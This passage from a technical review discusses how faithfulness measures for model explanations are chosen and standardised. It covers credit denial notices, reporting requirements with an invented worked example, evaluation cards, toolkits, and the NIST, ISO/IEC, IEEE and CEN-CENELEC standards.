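| Reasons named | Average Shapley contribution | Average fall from correcting one alone | Fall from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| History, utilisation | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Each notice ranks first in one column, and the last column is comprehensiveness. If approval required the score to fall by 6, an applicant who corrected both problems named by the Wells Fargo procedure would still be refused, while one who corrected utilisation and delinquency would be approved.

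Shanklin and colleagues use their example to argue that the educational purpose counts against Shapley values. If the lender had recorded the applicant's utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting that entry alone would lower the score by 4. But they don't recommend ranking factors by their individual effects either, because if two problems were each enough to trigger a penalty, both would get zero, like the dog detector's ears.

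Shapley values are easier to defend if the notice is meant to justify the decision. Barocas and colleagues distinguish telling people which factors dominated a decision from telling them how to get a different one, and they associate principal reasons with the former. If the notice serves that first purpose, it makes sense to divide a joint effect between the factors responsible, even if this makes the notice less useful as advice. The law's other purpose, preventing discrimination, also depends on lenders revealing their actual grounds, whether or not the applicant can change them.

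Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this conflict or the choice of assessment and combination rules. The case therefore supports only part of a specification. It gives good reasons to prefer a reference near the approval threshold, but does not show that Shapley values, comprehensiveness or any other measure in the table is right for these notices.

### If every setting has its own measure

If lenders, hospitals and image researchers each justify their own measure in this way, scores can't be compared across fields, and the shared progress that Blücher and colleagues hoped for becomes harder to achieve. A flexible standard is also easier to abuse. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that researchers can often find ordinary settings that favour a chosen method, and a researcher who finds such a setting could write the justification afterwards.

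The best reply is that comparability was already missing, because papers that both report "faithfulness" may be testing different claims. Stating the specification at least shows which results can be compared, such as those from two studies of credit models that use the same reference, comparisons and scoring rule, or from an image study and a text study that test the same kind of claim. A method that ranks first under several justified specifications also has a stronger case than one that ranks first under a single measure with no stated claim.

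This reply works for ranking explanations, but not for comparing models. Under the functional, two measures count as the same if they rank the explanations of each output identically, even if one shifts and rescales its scores differently for each model. AOPC and the normalised version by Edin and colleagues therefore count as the same, although they can rank models in opposite orders. Two lenders could adopt the same specification, justify it equally well, and still be unable to tell from their scores whose notices were more faithful.

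## What a generally accepted standard would have to fix

To compare the faithfulness of their notices, two lenders would need a shared specification, the same test cases, the range of scores possible for each model, and someone other than themselves to choose the settings. A standard could provide these by fixing one measure for everyone, requiring a set of measures and settings, or letting each team choose a measure as long as it declares and justifies the choice.

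### Three designs

The best argument for one fixed measure is that laboratories running the same test on the same model can compare their results immediately, and nobody can pick favourable settings. The main drawback is that any flaw in the measure affects every study. If the field had settled on symmetric relevance gain with one filler, for example, methods that use that filler would have a permanent advantage, and the rankings might change with a different filler.

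One measure also cannot serve everyone who needs a test. Dembinsky and colleagues separate tests that work on a deployed model and its actual explanations from tests that alter the model or require a specially built one. The second kind, such as ROAR or a benchmark with known answers, can compare explanation methods in general, but an auditor can't use it to check whether the reasons in a particular letter are right.

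A battery of tests, such as Meta-Rank or LATEC, makes it harder for a method to win by luck. It also exposes disagreement, as LATEC did over occlusion. But whoever assembles the battery influences which method wins, as LATEC's three identical columns showed. Batteries also take a lot of computation, and an average rank over tests of different claims doesn't clearly support any of those claims.

A rule that studies must state and justify their faithfulness measure suits fields that need to support different claims, such as lending and medical imaging. It takes little effort to follow, and it lets readers see which results test the same thing. But two studies can follow the rule and still not be comparable, and a team can write its justification after seeing the scores.

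The best standard seems to be a mixture in which every study declares its claim and settings, and a maintainer publishes ready-made profiles that each fix the settings for one kind of claim on one kind of data. Teams that use the same profile could compare their numbers. A team with an unusual claim could choose its own settings, but its numbers would not be comparable with those of other teams. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose something similar in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, with core measures that are hard to manipulate and separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance. They also want the measures to rest on human judgement, which would be a mistake for faithfulness because a correct heatmap can look absurd to people.

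### Nine requirements

Each of these requirements would have prevented or exposed a problem in an earlier study or example.

1. State the claim that the score supports. In the four-feature example by Shanklin and colleagues, the best explanation depended on whether highlighting meant "the model needs these" or "these are enough".
2. Give the exact formula and say whether higher or lower is better. Blücher and colleagues labelled the same score both ways on one page.
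3. Name the imputer and patch size, and report results under several imputers. On MNIST, saliency came first with uniform noise and LRP came first with blur.
4. Use public model checkpoints (saved copies of the trained network) and fixed data. LRP was the worst method for one network on ImageNet and did much better for two others on the same images.
5. Report the random-order score and the best and worst possible scores for each model. Random rankings of the AND model's features outscored a perfect ranking of the OR model's.
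6. Show that the measure detects known errors. PGI failed to prefer the true explanation in three of ten cases with deliberately deceptive models.
7. Put error bars on the differences between methods. In the tumour study by Afshar and colleagues, five methods were practically tied, so their order meant little.
8. Let someone other than a method's author choose the settings. On PneumoniaMNIST, ordinary settings could put any of three methods first.
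9. Give the test a version number and a maintainer. ROAR had been in use for four years when Rong and colleagues showed that the holes it leaves in images can reveal the answer.

The sixth requirement is the hardest to meet, because a measure can detect errors on an artificial model and miss them on a real one. The third requirement has an exception when the claim specifies the filler, as in "compared with a black image", because results under other fillers can't count against that claim.

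### A minimum report, filled in

Suppose a team compares two explanation methods, P and Q, for a network that detects disease in photographs of leaves. The following report would meet the requirements. The study and all its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probability of "diseased" falls fastest when healthy leaf replaces the patches that the explanation ranks highest |
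| Measure | Deletion score, the area under the curve of probability against the share of patches replaced; lower is better; 12 patches per image |
| Main imputer | A generative model trained only on healthy leaves |
| Other imputers | Mean colour and blur |
| Model and data | ResNet50, three training runs, all files public; 200 public photographs of diseased leaves |
| Fillers inside the methods | P uses the mean colour; Q uses none |
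| Known-error check | On a copy of the network that blanks four patches before processing, the measure preferred the original ranking to one with a blanked patch moved to the top in 194 of 200 cases |
| Settings | Leaf-image profile, version 1.0, unchanged; neither method's authors maintain it |

The scores are averages over the photographs and training runs.

| Imputer | P | Q | Random orders | Best possible | Worst possible | P minus Q (95% interval) |
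|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy leaf | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.81 | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.02) |
| Mean colour | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.66 | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.04) |
| Blur | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |

These results support the narrow conclusion that P ranks the patches better than Q for this network and this claim. P's larger lead under the mean colour may come from using the same filler as the test. The tie under blur is not strong evidence against the claim, because a blurred leaf may still show that it is diseased. A team that published only one of the last two rows could have reported an exaggerated lead or no difference, depending on which row it chose.

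Twelve patches per photograph is a coarse division, but it lets the team calculate the limits exactly. Each photograph has 4,096 combinations of present and missing patches, so 200 photographs need 819,200 runs of the network for each imputer and training run. With finer patches, the team would have to estimate the limits with a search, as Edin and colleagues did for long texts. The known-error check would catch a measure that rewards features the network ignores, but not one that favours blurry heatmaps.

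### The XAI Evaluation Card

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (May 2026) proposed a form for documenting measures, modelled on the "model cards" that developers use to describe what a model does and for whom. They had read eleven surveys of evaluation and found that, across this work, authors often do not say which property a measure targets, state the conditions under which it is valid, test its stability, address its conflicts with other measures, or provide code.

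The card has four parts:

- **Identity:** the measure's name, the property it targets, and whether the evidence comes from proxy tasks, user studies or experts at work.
- **Scope and context:** the models and data it applies to, and its assumptions.
- **Implementation and validation:** the code, the evidence for the measure, its known failures, and how a method could score well without being better.
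- **Relationships and limitations:** where it agrees or conflicts with other measures, and which to prefer in a given setting.

Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in a card for the deletion score. Under gaming risk, they describe a method that selects pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so the model's confidence falls for the wrong reason. They also recommend prioritizing deletion over insertion when the user needs to find the features a model cannot do without, such as in a safety audit. This recommendation is close to the stated claim in the first requirement.

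The example also gets the direction of the deletion score wrong. According to the card, unnatural pixels would produce a high score, and redundant features would make it "artificially low despite a good explanation". Under the definition by Petsiuk and colleagues, whose paper the card cites, the reverse is true. Unnatural pixels that lower the model's confidence shrink the area under the confidence curve, which counts as a better score, while redundant features keep the area large. The template has no field for the formula or for which direction is better, and adding them would probably have exposed the error.

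A larger limitation is that the card is for studies that introduce a measure. The deletion card lists zeros, mean values and blur as possible fillers, but someone who later uses deletion to promote a new method would not have to say which filler they chose. Because the card documents only the test, a study would still need something like the leaf report for its result. Gipiškis and Kurasova call the card a minimal standard and deliberately do not require any particular measure or validation procedure.

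### A catalogue and shared code

Anyone writing profiles could start from the VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues, which found more than 400 measures in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups by how they work. Of these, 18 directly test fidelity and three more do so partly. Measures in the largest group, with 119 references, compare explanations with annotated or artificial answers. Those in another group, with 75 references, use the explanation to decide how to change the input.

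Sorting measures into groups does not make their scores comparable. Dembinsky and colleagues merged measures that differed only in settings or dataset details, which is sensible in a catalogue. But Wickstrøm and colleagues reversed rankings by changing such settings, so two scores from the same group can still conflict. Dembinsky and colleagues ran no experiments to test which measures agree, and they found few that come with a threshold for a good explanation. They recommend using several complementary measures with different reasonable settings and comparing the results with random or naive baselines.

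Teams also program the same measure differently, and shared software could remove this source of disagreement. Dembinsky and colleagues list 27 measures for Quantus and 11 for OpenXAI, the two best-known toolkits. Quantus covers six properties, including faithfulness and robustness, while OpenXAI covers faithfulness and stability. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite a 2023 review in which Le and others counted 86 measures across 17 toolkits, so there is no single shared toolkit.

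Toolkits can also use the same word for different calculations. Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *XAI_EVALS*, present a package that defines faithfulness as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x)-f(x'_i)\right|\cdot|a_i|,$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $x'_i$ is the input after a change to that feature. Higher is better. On the toy model $f = 3A + B + 2C + 0D$ from the first section, setting each feature to zero lowers the output by 3, 5, 2 and 0. The table compares this formula with faithfulness correlation, computed one feature at a time.

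| Attribution for A, B, C, D | XAI_EVALS faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 2, 0 (correct) | 9.5 | 1.00 |
| 30, 50, 20, 0 (ten times too large) | 95 | 1.00 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 (all credit to B) | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| −3, −5, −2, 0 (every sign wrong) | 9.5 | −1.00 |

The package's formula gives the correct attribution a lower score than one that ignores $A$ and $C$, and anyone can raise a score by multiplying the attributions. Its printed formula for sufficiency gives a high value when the highlighted features fail to preserve the output, but the accompanying text says that a high value is good. A maintainer would catch errors like these by running every measure on a few toy models before releasing the code.

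Even identical, correct code would not make results match unless the settings matched too. In most of the conflicts described earlier, a single team ran all the tests, so differences in code can't be the main cause. Hedström, who led the work on Quantus, also showed, with two other researchers, how far ordinary settings can change which method ranks first. Toolkits make tests easier to run and repeat, but there is no good evidence that they have made rankings agree across laboratories.

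### What the formal standards say

Several standards bodies have written about explainable AI, but none of their published scopes, principles or definitions includes a faithfulness test with a formula or a passing score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) set out four principles for explainable AI. A system should give reasons for its outputs, make those reasons understandable to its users, ensure they "correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output", and operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. The third principle, called explanation accuracy, defines faithfulness but does not specify how to measure it.

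The main international document is TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that ISO/IEC (2025) issued in September 2025. It is meant to give guidance, and its introduction describes it as a non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches. One clause, about two pages long, covers evaluating explanations. The document defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to.

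Behavioural accuracy differs from NIST's requirement. In the two-lamp pictures, an explanation that names the unused centre lamp would have perfect behavioural accuracy, although it is wrong about how the network works. ISO/IEC also allow an explanation to express either a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which only has to be sufficient for the decision. They note that an explanation for end users can prioritise comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A company could follow these definitions and give applicants useful explanations that are not faithful in the sense used here.

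The engineering association IEEE has finished a guide to explainable AI (XAI) and is developing a standard. The guide's scope includes "performance evaluation of XAI" but doesn't specify a measure (IEEE, 2024). The standard matters more because it would set mandatory requirements for calling a system explainable. IEEE first authorised the project in February 2021, with an expiry date at the end of 2025 (*Standard for XAI*, 2021). In November 2025 it approved a new authorisation, under the title *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), and it lists the project as active. The project's scope distinguishes partially from fully explainable systems but gives no test for either.

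European standards could have the strongest legal effect. The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, the law presumes that systems that follow it comply with the Act, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published by the Commission's research centre, the JRC. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2026 as the date for the first of these standards, which will then be reviewed before any listing.

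None of the published standards that bear on transparency or compliance is a test of explanations. The list kept by Portail Qualité, a public website in Luxembourg, includes a finished standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, while the standard on risk management was still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is a taxonomy of the information that developers might disclose about a system. Two parts of a framework on trustworthy AI are closer to the subject:

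- CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) contains the first part, on logging, which went to national members for comment in May 2026.
- A later part covers transparency and human oversight. The entry for it from Serbia's standards body, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), promises terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, but does not mention faithfulness.

A European rule about explanations would most likely appear in the part on transparency. That part covers AI systems in every sector, so it would be a poor place to prescribe a single deletion score.

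### Who could require it, and how soon

Conferences could act fastest. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding their card to the reproducibility checklists that authors already complete, starting with specialist workshops. Reviewers would check whether the important fields contain enough detail. A language model could fill in facts such as the type of data to reduce the work, while authors would judge the gaming risks and known failures themselves.

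The rule would do more if it applied to every paper that reports a faithfulness score. The papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed all came from twelve conferences, so a few programme committees could apply the rule to much of the research on explanation methods. They would have less influence over applied papers in fields such as medicine and engineering. Most of the applied papers in Mainali and Weber's sample reported no evaluation, so journals in those fields would have to ask for an evaluation before they could ask for a standard one.

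A regulator can impose a standard on companies that would never submit a paper, but its mistakes are harder to undo. If companies had to pass a flawed test to comply with the law, they would build explanations to pass it, and replacing the test would mean changing systems already in use. Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulation needs reliable measures soon. Their concern is reasonable, but regulators should also be careful about who supplies the tests. Seth and Sankarapu, for example, helped write a package that scores Backtrace, an explanation method Sankarapu helped develop, alongside rival methods.

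Measures have also changed faster than formal standards. A re-test cast doubt on symmetric relevance gain less than two years after the paper on it appeared, while IEEE's project needed a second authorisation after nearly five years. A formal standard that adopted the best measure available when drafting began could easily have been out of date on publication.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have faced a similar conflict between speed and care. In October 2025, they decided to speed up several delayed AI standards. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the final vote if it gets a positive result when national members comment on it, and the committee will address the comments in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. This is reasonable for a document that describes good practice,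 but a new version of a faithfulness test could reverse published rankings, so researchers would need to keep their models and explanations to rescore them.

It is safest for formal standards to require disclosure and for a separate maintainer to publish the measures, so that the measures can change without a new law or a five-year drafting process. A regulator could already require a company to state what its explanations are meant to show, how it tested them and how random explanations scored. But it should wait before setting a pass mark. If the pass mark for comprehensiveness were 0.7, for example, a perfect explanation of the OR model would fail and an average random ranking of the AND model would pass.
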